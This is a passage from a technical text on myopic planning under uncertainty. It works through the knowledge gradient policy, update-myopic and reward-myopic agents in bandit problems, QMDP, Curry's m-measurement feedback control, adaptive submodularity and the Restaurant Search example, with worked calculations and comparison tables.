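Had the agent learned nothing, it would have expected $(s-1)\max_b \mu_b$ from those later pulls. Subtracting this from every arm's value doesn't change their order, and it leaves

$$\text{score}(a) = \mu_a + (s-1)\,\nu_a, \qquad \nu_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \mu'_b \mid a\right] - \max_b \mu_b.$$

The term $\nu_a$ is the expected rise in the best arm's estimate from one observation of arm $a$. Pulling the arm with the highest score is called the knowledge gradient policy. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) describes it as a single improvement to the policy of picking the arm that looks best and staying with it forever. The improvement is to allow one observation before committing to an arm.

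For the new machine in the example, a win is as likely as a loss and would raise the best estimate from 4/7 to 2/3, so $\nu = 1/2 \times (2/3 - 4/7) = 1/21$, or about 0.048. For the old machine $\nu = 0$, since no single result can put the new one ahead. The old machine's score is 0.571 however many pulls are left. The new machine's score grows with the number of pulls:

| Pulls left ($s$) | Score of the old machine | Score of the new machine | Choice |
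|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.500 | old |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.548 | old |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.595 | new |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.929 | new |

UCB1, the exploration-bonus rule from the previous section, would try the new machine in every row because it tries each arm once first, even on the last pull, when the agent can no longer use the information. The knowledge gradient takes the remaining time into account without any tuning by the designer, and its bonus depends on how the arms compare. If the old machine's estimate were 0.7, the bonus would be zero, because one win would raise the new machine's estimate only to 2/3.

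Edwards and colleagues prove that $\nu_a$ is zero exactly when no possible result from arm $a$ would change which arm looks best. This can happen only when payoffs have a limit in the relevant direction, as when every pull gives 0 or 1. Rewards that follow a bell curve have no upper or lower limit, so a sufficiently extreme result could always change which arm looks best, and every arm keeps some bonus, though it may be tiny.

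Arms are correlated when a result from one changes the agent's estimate of another. The formula also works in this case, because it takes the maximum over all the updated estimates. Suppose one of two machines always pays 1 and the other never pays, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A third machine always pays 0.6. Pulling either unknown machine identifies the good one, so the agent's best estimate is certain to rise from 0.6 to 1, and $\nu = 0.4$. If each of the two machines were instead independently good or bad with even odds, a loss on one would leave the estimate for the other at 0.5, and the best estimate would stay at 0.6. The best estimate would then rise by 0.4 only half the time, so $\nu = 0.2$.

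### How much of the learning does it count?

In endless bandit problems with discounting, the knowledge gradient can be compared with an exact measure, the Gittins index. An arm's index is the fixed payment per pull at which a farsighted agent would be indifferent between trying the arm and taking the payment forever. The index is higher than the arm's estimated average reward, and Edwards and colleagues call the difference the learning bonus. The knowledge gradient's bonus estimates the same quantity from one observation.

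With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per pull, the multiplier $s-1$ in the formula becomes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the combined weight of all the later pulls. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 9, the same as in a game of ten undiscounted pulls. Suppose an agent can choose between an untried machine, again with every win probability equally likely, and one that pays a fixed amount $K$. With $C_m = 1$, it is indifferent when

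$$0.5 + 9\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right) = 10K,$$

which gives $K = 0.636$. The same calculation with more observations gives these results:

| Cutoff | Highest fixed payment the agent would give up to try the new machine |
|---|---|
| No learning | 0.500 |
| $C_m = 1$ (knowledge gradient) | 0.636 |
| $C_m = 2$ | 0.681 |
| $C_m = 3$ | 0.695 |
| $C_m = \infty$ (Gittins index) | 0.703 |

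One observation captures about two thirds of the true learning bonus in this example, and two observations capture nearly nine tenths. The knowledge gradient makes the wrong choice only when the fixed payment lies between 0.636 and 0.703. Below that range it correctly tries the machine, and above it the machine isn't worth trying. This helps explain why such a crude assumption can work well on bandits. The agent's estimate of the value of learning can be far off, and its choice will still be right unless the two options are close in value.

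### From choosing a design to earning along the way

Operations researchers used this rule years before Evans and colleagues wrote about update-myopia. According to Edwards and colleagues, Gupta and Miescke originated it for *ranking and selection*, the problem of finding the best of several options by testing them. For example, an engineer with five designs and a budget of fifty tests may care only about which design goes into production. The tests earn nothing, so the score has no $\mu_a$ term, and the engineer tests the design with the highest $\nu_a$.

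Researchers paid the idea little attention until Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed its theory in 2008, still for pure information collection. They extended it to correlated beliefs in a 2009 paper that later received a Test of Time Award. The citation on *The Knowledge Gradient*, a web page of readings on the method, credits this paper with introducing the method for measurements that may be both costly and noisy. Correlation matters a good deal in such cases because a laboratory that is choosing among hundreds of similar compounds, but can run only thirty tests, has to learn about most of the compounds from tests on others.

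Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted the rule in 2012 to problems where the agent earns rewards while it learns. Their version is the one derived above, with the immediate reward added back and $\nu_a$ multiplied by the number of later pulls. When the horizon is long, an agent using it chooses almost exactly as if it were only collecting information, as in the original rule. In the earlier example, with 1,000 pulls left, the new machine's bonus is $999/21$, or about 48, so the difference of 0.07 between the two machines' immediate rewards hardly matters.

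Ryzhov and colleagues tested the knowledge gradient on bandits with normally distributed rewards and found that it performed well against a policy that approximates the Gittins index, which is hard to compute exactly. No rule can beat the exact index on average when the arms are independent and the discounted game never ends, so doing well against the approximation shows only that the knowledge gradient is a competitive heuristic.

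Later work found weaknesses in the rule. Edwards and colleagues point out that the early results were promising but covered only a limited range of models, and that the rule's proponents had published versions for win-or-lose and several other kinds of payoff without testing their performance. In some of these problems, the rule can choose an arm that has both a lower estimated payoff and less left to learn than another arm, which an exact Gittins policy never does. In their simulations, a modified version that uses the knowledge gradient to approximate the Gittins index did well across a range of bandits. On bandits with bell-curve payoffs and correlated arms, where the original rule might have been expected to excel, they found that it did not outperform competing methods by enough to justify the extra computation.

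In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) construct a search problem in which the knowledge gradient checks candidates one by one, although a better rule could eliminate half the remaining candidates with each test. With 1,024 candidates, the knowledge gradient would need hundreds of tests and the better rule about ten. They built the example to expose this weakness, so we can infer little from it about how often the knowledge gradient fails in practice, but it does show that planning one observation ahead is not always enough.

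### The chapter's comparison with the optimal agent

Evans and colleagues compared an update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ to the optimal agent and report that the two performed similarly. The agents chose between two arms, each of which could give a reward of 1 on either 40% or 60% of pulls. The true rate was 40% for the first arm and 60% for the second. Each agent started with a probability of 0.5 that the first arm was a 60% arm and 0.6 that the second was. Each played ten games of five pulls, with almost no softmax noise.

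Ten short games are too few to show much about how the agents differ. The average reward in a five-pull game has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the average over ten games has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.10. Always pulling the worse arm instead of the better one would lower the average by 0.2, which is only about two standard errors. Detecting a difference of 0.01 with the same confidence would take nearly 4,000 games per agent.

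An exercise for the reader is to provide stronger evidence that the two agents are equivalent on this problem. Their equivalence can be proved. A win multiplies the odds that an arm is a good one by 1.5, and a loss divides them by 1.5. The starting odds are 1 for the first arm and 1.5 for the second, so the second arm starts exactly one win ahead. Each pull moves an arm one step up or down, so a single result can bring the trailing arm level but can never put it in front. One observation therefore has no value, and the update-myopic agent pulls the arm that is ahead.

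The optimal agent does the same. With one pull left, this is clearly the best choice. Suppose it is also the best policy for every game up to some length, and consider a game one pull longer. If the agent starts with the trailing arm, the leader will still be ahead or level afterwards, so pulling the leader next is optimal. But pulling the same two arms in the opposite order gives the same expected total, and starting with the leader also leaves the agent free to choose a better second pull. So it never gains by starting with the trailing arm, and the argument extends one pull at a time to games of any length.

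The agents differ only in how they choose when the arms are tied, which doesn't affect the expected total. Even a reward-myopic agent with $C_g = 1$ would play this game optimally. So the test is weak evidence for update-myopia, because exploration has no value in it and any agent that picks the arm with the higher estimate would have passed. The old and new machines would have made a better test, because a greedy agent with three or more pulls left wouldn't try the new machine first.

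Evans and colleagues timed one game for each agent at every length from two to eight pulls, and report that the update-myopic agent's running time grew more slowly. This is because it has fewer possible records of wins and losses to consider. In a general win-or-lose bandit with two arms and eight pulls, a farsighted agent has to plan for 330 different records. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ considers at most five at each choice, the present one and the four that could follow it. With sixteen pulls, the farsighted agent has to plan for 3,876 records, while the update-myopic agent still considers at most five at each choice.

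The measurements are rough because there is only one timing at each length, and they note that they hadn't optimized either program for bandits. A program that stored its results efficiently could solve games this small exactly in a fraction of a second. The computing time saved by the knowledge gradient becomes important with many arms, since it needs only one score per arm.

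## How do the two agents differ on the same problem?

An update-myopic agent is wrong only about how much it will learn, so it makes no mistakes when it has nothing to learn. A reward-myopic agent can make mistakes whenever something important happens after its cutoff, even if it knows everything about the world.

### When nothing is hidden

Suppose the four stages of climbing the mountain that gets more exhausting all the way to the summit give rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4. The summit then gives 20 on the fifth step, and staying in the valley gives 0. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ adds up all five rewards, gets 10, and climbs. A reward-myopic agent with $C_g = 4$ counts only the four negative rewards, so it stays in the valley and repeats the same calculation on the next step. It would stay even if the summit gave 2,000, but it would start climbing immediately if $C_g$ were 5.

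The same agent also accepts bad bargains. With $C_g = 4$, it takes 5 now in return for giving up 50 on the fifth step. The loss comes within its cutoff one step later, when the agent can no longer refuse.

The update-myopic agent has to plan to the end to avoid these mistakes, so its cutoff saves no computation in a fully visible world.

The update-myopic agent also has to expect to keep seeing where it is. If every step goes as intended, the agent can work out its position from its moves, so ignoring later observations does no harm. But Evans and colleagues also describe a hike in wet weather, in which Alice slips sideways on one step in ten. If her position counted as an observation, an update-myopic Alice would plan most of the hike as if she couldn't see where she was. Her chance of taking ten steps without a slip is about 35%, so she might plan a needlessly wide detour around the steep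 hill. For the agent to plan perfectly when nothing is hidden, the cutoff must apply only to facts it can't see directly.

### One bandit for every agent

Suppose a known arm pays 0.7 on every trial, and an unknown arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. Both agents start by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. There are $N$ trials, and the agents choose without noise.

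On the first trial, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.2 less than the known arm. There is a 30% chance that it is better than the known arm, and in those cases its reward averages 0.85, which is 0.15 more. An agent that could learn which arm is better without losing any reward would therefore gain an average of $0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.045$ per trial, or 45 over a thousand trials. A sensible agent should therefore accept a small loss of reward to find out.

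The agent with $C_m = 1$ never tries the unknown arm. One win would raise its estimate for that arm to 2/3, still below 0.7, so it would go back to the known arm whether it won or lost. It values trying the unknown arm at $0.5 + 0.7(N-1) = 0.7N - 0.2$, which is always less than the $0.7N$ it expects from staying with the known arm. In the knowledge gradient formula, a longer horizon multiplies the value of one observation, but here that value is zero.

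With $C_m = 2$, the agent can plan for two wins in a row, which would raise its estimate to 3/4. Its best plan that begins with the unknown arm is to leave after the first loss and to stay for good after two wins. There are three ways this can go:

- It loses the first trial, with probability 1/2, and takes 0.7 on the other $N-1$.
- It wins and then loses, with probability 1/6, and takes 0.7 on the other $N-2$.
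- It wins twice, with probability 1/3, and expects 0.75 on the other $N-2$.

The two trial pulls themselves bring in $1/2 + 1/2 \cdot 2/3 = 0.833$ on average, because the agent makes the second pull only after a win. The total is

$$0.833 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7)(N-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7)(N-2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.75)(N-2) = 0.7167N - 0.25.$$

This beats $0.7N$ when $N/60 > 0.25$, or $N > 15$. The agent is indifferent at 15 trials and tries the unknown arm from 16. A third observation lets it plan to leave if it loses after two wins, which raises the total to $0.725N - 0.275$ and lowers the threshold to 12 trials. A fourth observation lowers it to 11.

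The fully farsighted agent's threshold requires backward induction. Let $G_t(w,\ell)$ be the most it can expect to gain, compared with taking the known arm on all $t$ remaining trials, after $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses on the unknown arm. Its estimate for that arm is $m = (w+1)/(w+\ell+2)$. Then $G_0 = 0$ and

$$G_t(w,\ell) = \max\left[0,\; m - 0.7 + m\,G_{t-1}(w+1,\ell) + (1-m)\,G_{t-1}(w,\ell+1)\right].$$

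The zero stands for going back to the known arm. The agent learns nothing there and has less and less time left, so it never has a reason to leave again.

The farsighted agent explores only when it has at least 11 trials. With 11, working back from the last trial gives a gain of 0.893 after three straight wins, when eight trials remain. After two wins the gain is $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.893 = 0.720$, since the agent would return to the known arm after a loss. After one win it is $-0.033 + 0.667 \times 0.720 = 0.446$, and after an initial loss it is zero, so trying the unknown arm is worth $-0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.446 = +0.023$. With 10 trials, the gain after one win is 0.387, and trying the unknown arm is worth $-0.0065$.

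A reward-myopic agent makes the choice that a farsighted agent would make with $\min(N, C_g)$ trials, so it needs a cutoff of at least 11. With $C_g = 10$, it can foresee a long run of wins and what it would do after each one, but it counts too few later trials to make up for the reward it gives up early.

| Agent | Its value for trying the unknown arm | When it tries the arm first |
|---|---|---|
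| $C_g = 1$ | 0.5, against 0.7 | never |
| $C_g = 10$ | at most 6.994, against 7 | never |
| $C_g = 11$ | 7.723, against 7.7, if $N \ge 11$ | from 11 trials |
| $C_m = 1$ | $0.7N - 0.2$ | never |
| $C_m = 2$ | $0.7167N - 0.25$ | from 16 trials |
| $C_m = 3$ | $0.725N - 0.275$ | from 12 trials |
| $C_m = 4$ | $0.7267N - 0.2817$ | from 11 trials |
| Fully farsighted | 7.723, against 7.7, at $N = 11$ | from 11 trials |

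(The formulas for $C_m = 2$, 3 and 4 assume there are enough trials left to use all the observations.)

Two agents that both start with the unknown arm may still give up on it at different times. Suppose there are 100 trials, and the agent wins the first and loses the second, so its estimate is back at 1/2 with 98 trials left. The agent with $C_m = 2$ leaves the unknown arm for good, because two more wins would raise its estimate only to 2/3. The agent with $C_g = 11$ also leaves, because it counts too few of the remaining trials. The agent with $C_m = 3$ can foresee three wins in a row, which would raise its estimate to 5/7, or 0.714. It expects to lose 0.26 on the attempt and gain $0.2 \times 95 \times 0.0143 = 0.271$ afterwards, so it narrowly favors continuing. The farsighted agent also continues, since it could follow the same plan.

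Even the agent with $C_m = 1$ can start choosing the unknown arm if something else makes it try the arm once and it wins. Its estimate is then 2/3, and one more win would raise that to 3/4. The agent will then pull the arm again without being made to if it has more than two trials left.

### An agent with both cutoffs

Evans and colleagues set the two cutoffs separately in their code, so an agent can have both. Such an agent would count $C_g$ rewards and expect to learn from $C_m$ observations. Its decision in the 0.7 bandit follows from the formulas above, with $\min(N, C_g)$ in place of $N$.

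The two limits can do more harm together than either does alone. With 100 trials, an agent with only a reward cutoff of $C_g = 12$ tries the unknown arm, as does an agent with only an update cutoff of $C_m = 2$. An agent with both cutoffs values trying the unknown arm at $0.7167 \times 12 - 0.25 = 8.35$ and the known arm at 8.4, so it takes the known arm, learns nothing, and repeats the choice until the end. It would need a reward cutoff of at least 16 to explore with $C_m = 2$.

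The update-myopic agent can plan faster. Consider a planner that looks 12 steps ahead, with two actions and two possible observations after each, and doesn't store repeated results. It has to consider about 8.4 million sequences of actions and observations if it accounts for learning throughout, but only 16,384 if it accounts for learning from just two observations.

The update cutoff makes no difference if it is at least $C_g - 1$. An observation after the last counted action comes too late to affect any reward the agent counts, so an agent with $C_g = 2$ and $C_m = 1$ is a reward-myopic agent. With $C_g = 1$, the agent is greedy whatever its update cutoff.

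### QMDP expects to learn everything

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP, the approximation that treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after one step. The planner first solves the problem as if it could see the true state $s$, which gives a value $Q_{MDP}(s,a)$ for every action. It then averages these values over its present belief:

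$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{MDP}(s,a).$$

In the 0.7 bandit, a QMDP planner expects to know the unknown arm's true probability by the second trial, and so to average 0.745 per trial from then on, whichever arm it pulls first. Only the first trial's expected reward differs between the two choices, so it pulls the known arm, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. With 100 trials, it expects a total of 74.455 but gets 70, because before every trial it again expects to learn the probability without having to pull the unknown arm.

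In any ordinary bandit, the same cancellation makes QMDP choose exactly like a greedy agent. But QMDP does account for future rewards, and it plans perfectly on the mountain, where nothing is hidden.

In their lecture slides *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto note that QMDP can still work surprisingly well. They describe a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or take a small penalty to listen. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the tiger and the reward move to random positions and the game continues.

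Suppose opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives $-100$, and listening gives $-1$. QMDP assumes the tiger's location will be known by the next step whatever the agent does now, so it again compares only immediate rewards. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of $-45$, so the agent listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of only $-6.5$, so it listens again. After a second sound from the left, the expected reward rises to about $+6.7$, so it opens the right-hand door.

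The agent listens only because listening carries the smallest penalty of its available actions, although its behavior looks just like careful information gathering. If it could also wait without penalty, it would wait forever. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 1$ would wait too, because a single sound isn't enough to make opening a door worthwhile. With $C_m = 2$ and at least three steps left, the agent would listen, because it would expect 4.975 from opening a door when two sounds agree, against a total penalty of 2 for listening twice.

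### Control engineers plan with a few measurements

An open-loop feedback controller replans after every measurement, but each time it plans as if it will never measure anything again, which is the opposite of QMDP's assumption. The controller is therefore update-myopic with a cutoff of zero. In the 0.7 bandit, it compares 0.5 per trial from the unknown arm with 0.7 from the known arm, so it always takes the known arm.

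Curry (1968), in *A New Algorithm for Suboptimal Stochastic Control*, proposed a method between this one and the optimal one. His controller also replans at every step, but it plans as if it will take $M$ more measurements. This is open-loop feedback control when $M = 0$, and it is optimal when $M$ is the number of measurements that actually remain. If the $M$ measurements are the next ones, it is update-myopic planning with $C_m = M$. Evans and colleagues cite work on the idea in machine learning and operations research, but it appeared in control engineering almost fifty years before their chapter.

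Curry's version is slightly more general because the designer can choose when the $M$ measurements take place. A controller could plan around a single measurement five steps from now and spend the first four steps getting into a good position to take it. This wouldn't help in the 0.7 bandit, since one result from the unknown arm isn't enough, no matter when it comes.

He tested the method on a simple system in which each control action shifts a number up or down and random noise disturbs it. The controller had seven stages to bring the number close to zero, and the final error counted far more than anything before it. Its sensor reported only whether the number was below $-1$, between $-1$ and 1, or above 1.

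The open-loop controller steered steadily towards zero, where the sensor would nearly always give the same reading. With $M = 1$, the controller instead kept the number near 1, where a small difference could change the reading, and made a large correction at the last moment. This roughly halved its uncertainty about the number. In 50 simulated runs, the open-loop controller's average cost was 17.1% higher. With a cruder sensor that had only two readings, the difference reached 44%. When errors along the way also counted heavily, the difference was always below 10%, because moving the number around to get better readings then added too much to the cost.

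*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) gives a clearer example of a controller that learns nothing because it doesn't plan to learn. The controller can act twice to hold a quantity near zero while a constant drift pushes it away. It doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the quantity, or even in which direction. Its average estimate of the effect is zero, so to an open-loop controller, acting takes effort and achieves nothing on average. It therefore does nothing at the first step, learns nothing about its influence, and does nothing again at the second. Its expected cost is 24.10. The best controller pushes by 1.67 at the first step, partly to see what happens, and has an expected cost of 17.60.

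In six other versions of the problem, however, the open-loop controller's cost was within 5% of the best Bar-Shalom and Tse found. In those versions it already had a reason to push at the first step, and it learned from the result by accident. Bar-Shalom and Tse also attributed its success to the short horizon. Three more sophisticated methods didn't consistently beat it. Bar-Shalom and Tse did not test Curry's method, but a controller with $M = 1$ would have been optimal in all seven versions, because with two actions only one observation can affect a later choice.

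Curry knew of no proof that performance improves as $M$ increases. Nearly twenty years later, *Proof of quasi-adaptivity for the m-measurement feedback class of stochastic control policies* (Bayard, 1987) showed that the method always does at least as well as the best plan fixed entirely in advance. That result doesn't settle whether a larger $M$ is better than a smaller one.

Computation was a more immediate problem. In *Dual Control and Identification Methods for Avionic Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, Tse, Tether and colleagues (1972) call the method "only slightly less complicated than the optimal approach" and say they know of no successful application. The knowledge gradient makes the same assumption but needs only a short formula for each arm, because after the last expected observation a bandit agent just pulls the arm with the highest estimate until the end. At that point,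 a controller still has to find a sequence of actions for a system it can observe only imperfectly, and Curry acknowledged that this could be hard even with $M = 1$. In his simulation, he avoided most of the difficulty by choosing a system where a known formula gives the rest of the plan.

### Q-learning and SARSA misjudge their future selves too

The errors that Evans and colleagues noted in Q-learning and SARSA come from the targets these methods learn from. After an action leads to a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, each method moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

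$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

The two targets differ only when the action the agent actually takes next, $a'_{\text{taken}}$, is not the one that looks best.

Suppose a learner explores on one step in ten, and a short path runs along the edge of a steep hill. Staying on the path is worth 10, but an exploratory step there means a fall worth $-10$. Q-learning values reaching the edge at 10, while SARSA values it at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. If a safe detour is worth 9, Q-learning will prefer the edge and SARSA will prefer the detour. SARSA's choice has the higher expected return as long as the learner keeps exploring at that rate.

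In the 0.7 bandit, however, neither method can calculate that two wins on the unknown arm would justify staying there. Each stores an estimate of the arm's value but no belief about how far that estimate might move, so the learner would try it only by chance or if a designer had set the arm's starting estimate high. An update-myopic agent with $C_m = 2$ and at least 16 trials left would try the arm deliberately.

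## When is it enough to count only the next few observations?

The knowledge gradient plans to learn from only one more observation, so it is optimal for an engineer with one test left. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved in 2008 that it is also optimal in the limit of infinitely many tests, if the results follow a bell curve. With such results, $\nu_a$, the expected gain from one observation of option $a$, is never exactly zero, but it shrinks as the agent tests that option. The agent therefore always returns to a neglected option, whose expected gain has not shrunk, and eventually learns the true average of every option.

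The second result is weak, since an engineer who tested the designs in rotation would also learn every average eventually. It also depends on the payoffs following a bell curve. With win-or-lose payoffs, the bonus can be zero for every arm even when there is still plenty to learn, as with the unknown arm that needed two wins in a row to overtake a fixed payment of 0.7.

Real problems allow more than one test but not infinitely many. In these problems, the loss from counting only the next few observations depends on whether later observations are worth more or less than the first.

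### Diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, studied agents that choose items one at a time and see a result after each choice. Their greedy rule picks the item with the largest expected immediate gain. If the gain is the improvement in a final decision, this rule is the original knowledge gradient, in which the tests themselves give no reward.

Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected gain from item $e$ after the results $\psi$. The problem is *adaptive submodular* if

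$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the results in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, no result can make an item more valuable than it was before.

One application is placing sensors that may fail. Suppose a building has six rooms in a row and three possible sensor sites. A sensor on the left covers rooms 1 to 3, one in the middle covers rooms 2 to 5, and one on the right covers rooms 4 to 6. Each works with probability 0.9, so at the start the left sensor is expected to cover 2.7 rooms. If the middle sensor works, the left one adds only room 1, and its value falls to 0.9. If the middle sensor fails, the left one's value stays at 2.7, so its value never rises in either case.

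With two sensors to place, the greedy rule puts the first in the middle, because a sensor there covers 3.6 rooms on average. After the second sensor, the average is 4.68 rooms. The best plan puts the first sensor on the left, then puts the second on the right if the first works and in the middle if it fails. This plan covers 5.49 rooms on average, so the greedy rule achieves 85% of the best possible result.

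Golovin and Krause prove that when a problem is adaptive submodular, and no item ever has a negative expected gain, the greedy rule gets at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value, or about 63%. To see why, suppose the best plan with $k$ choices is worth $V^*$, and the greedy agent has reached some lower value. If it carried out the whole of the best plan now, on top of what it already has, it would end with at least $V^*$ on average. Those $k$ choices would therefore close the entire gap between them. None of them can be worth more later in the plan than it is now, so at least one must close $1/k$ of the gap immediately. The greedy agent picks an item at least that good. After $k$ choices, the remaining gap is at most

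$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k V^* \le \frac{V^*}{e}.$$

If the greedy agent gets twice as many choices as the best plan, the guarantee rises to 86%.

A possible loss of 37% is substantial, but under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss for this whole class of problems. Looking a few steps further ahead may therefore help in a particular case but can't improve the general guarantee. Diminishing returns also save computing time, because an item's score can't rise and the agent can skip rescoring items whose old scores are already too low. This made the greedy rule 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor problems.

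Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, used the same idea to derive the first performance bound for the knowledge gradient with a limited number of tests. The bound applies when the value of information is submodular, which they show for problems with two alternatives. This can't hold for every kind of payoff, because in the choice between an unknown win-or-lose arm and a fixed payoff of 0.7, which also has two alternatives, the second observation is worth more than the first.

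### When the first observation is worth nothing

Suppose an investor can take a sure payment of 6 or a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with even odds. Before choosing, she can buy independent forecasts, each of which is right 60% of the time. One favourable forecast raises the gamble's expected payoff from 5 to 6, which only matches the sure payment, so a single forecast is worth nothing. Two favourable forecasts raise it to 6.92, which is 0.92 more than the sure payment. Both forecasts are favourable 26% of the time, so a pair is worth $0.26 \times 0.92 = 0.24$. An investor with $C_m = 1$, who counts only the next forecast, would never pay for one, however cheap it was.

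The gains don't arrive smoothly after that either. Three forecasts are worth 0.24, the same as two, and four are worth 0.41. (Two favourable results out of three leave the investor indifferent, just as one out of one did.)

Improving a single forecast has a similar effect. A forecast that is right with probability $q$ is worth nothing until $q$ passes 0.6, and $5q - 3$ after that. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information can have increasing returns of this kind. Their theorem covered problems with finitely many states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) gave conditions for the same effect in a more general setting.

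Economists can partly avoid the problem by changing how they measure information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure gives a value curve with no increasing returns, while another almost always gives a curve with some. For instance, if the investor's forecast reveals the truth with probability $p$ and is otherwise blank, it is worth $2p$, so every increase in $p$ is worth the same. An update-myopic agent can't change the measure in this way, because its cutoff counts whole observations.

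Increasing returns also affect how an agent should spread its tests. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to test all of them equally, because a few noisy tests of each may not show enough to improve the final choice. They also found that returns diminish once the agent has tested each alternative enough times. A short cutoff is therefore more likely to mislead an agent that has run few tests.

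Increasing returns can also hide the advantage of halving the candidates in a search like Russo and Van Roy's, which starts with 1,024. If the agent has to name the right candidate at the end, one yes-or-no question raises its chance of being right from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024, whether it asks about one candidate or half of them, so an agent with $C_m = 1$ has no reason to prefer halving.

A one-step agent that would do badly with its real objective can sometimes do well with a substitute. The chance of naming the right candidate has increasing returns, but the total probability of the candidates ruled out has diminishing returns. The first halving removes 512 candidates, the next 256, and so on. An agent that greedily maximizes this second quantity splits the remaining candidates in half with each question. Golovin and Krause prove that this approach is near-optimal for identifying a hypothesis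 through tests, as in medical diagnosis.

### Choosing a machine that is worse in both respects

Counting only one observation also explains the knowledge gradient's *dominated* choices, which are worse for both payoff and learning. In a simple case that follows from the general construction of Edwards and colleagues, an agent has lost its only pull of one slot machine and both pulls of another. If it started out treating every win probability as equally likely, its estimates are now 1/3 and 1/4. The first machine is clearly the better choice because its estimate is higher and the agent knows less about it.

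If the agent pulls the first machine and loses, its estimate falls to 1/4, level with the second. If it wins, the first machine moves further ahead. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so the first machine's bonus is zero. A win on the second machine, however, would raise that machine's estimate to 2/5 and put it in front. This gives a bonus of

$$\nu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{5} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{60}$$

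for each later pull. With seven pulls left, the second machine scores $1/4 + 6/60 = 0.35$ and the first scores 0.333, so the agent pulls the worse machine.

If the agent wins on the second machine, it then switches to the first. The second machine's estimate is now 2/5, and a loss would bring it level with the first, so its bonus is zero. The first machine gets a bonus of 1/30 per later pull, so with six pulls left it scores 0.5, against 0.4 for the second. This switch is a mistake, because an optimal agent never leaves a machine just after winning on it.

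Edwards and colleagues propose three corrections. The simplest forbids dominated choices. The second recalculates the leader's bonus as if its nearest rival were as far ahead as it is actually behind. The first machine leads by 1/12, so the agent imagines a rival 1/12 ahead of it, at 5/12, and calculates how far a win would lift the first machine above that rival. The third scores each machine separately, using the same fixed-payment calculation that gave 0.636 for an untried machine.

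| Rule, with seven pulls left | Score of the first machine | Score of the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Leader's bonus recalculated | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Separate fixed payments | 0.444 | 0.340 |

How much this error reduces the total reward depends on how often the arms win. In simulations with ten arms and every win probability equally likely, forbidding dominated choices made almost no difference. With that many arms, at least one usually has an estimate above 1/2, and the error occurs mainly below that, where a win moves an estimate further than a loss does. But when wins were rare and the discount factor was 0.98, the original knowledge gradient did worse than a greedy agent that gave no weight to learning. This weakness matters in practice because low success rates are normal in direct mail and online advertising. With normally distributed rewards,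 the knowledge gradient never chooses a dominated arm, although it can still undervalue what it would learn from the leading arm.

### Restaurant Search

So far, the agent could make any observation immediately. Evans and colleagues designed Restaurant Search to show what happens when it has to travel first. The agent is in a foreign city and wants a good meal without much walking. It can judge an unfamiliar restaurant only by going to the door and seeing how busy it is. Each step lowers its utility by 0.01. The agent knows that restaurant A is worth 3. B and C could each be worth any whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely. D and E are further away. One is worth 5 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which.

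The best plan is to walk to D and look inside. If D is the good one, the agent eats there, and if not, it goes to E. Either way it gets a meal worth 5, minus only a few hundredths for the walk.

Suppose D's door is six steps away, so the agent's sixth observation from now is the one at the door. An agent with $C_m = 5$ plans as if it will learn nothing from that observation. It imagines standing in front of D and still not knowing whether the restaurant is good. It therefore values D and E at an average of 2.5 each and prefers A. It already counts the reward from the meal, so a longer reward horizon wouldn't help.

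As the cutoff grows, the agent's plans improve in jumps. Ignoring the cost of walking, they look like this:

| Doors the agent expects to learn from | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Go to A | 3 |
| B | Look at B, and go to A unless B is worth 4 or 5 | 3.5 |
| B and C | Look at both, then choose the best of A, B and C | 3.86 |
| D | Look at D, and go to E if D is worth 0 | 5 |

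When D is six steps away, raising $C_m$ from 4 to 5 doesn't make D more attractive, but raising it from 5 to 6 makes D worth the walk. An agent with a shorter cutoff might still find the good restaurant by luck. If it walks to B and D is close by, D may then be within its cutoff, and the agent will count the value of looking there when it replans.

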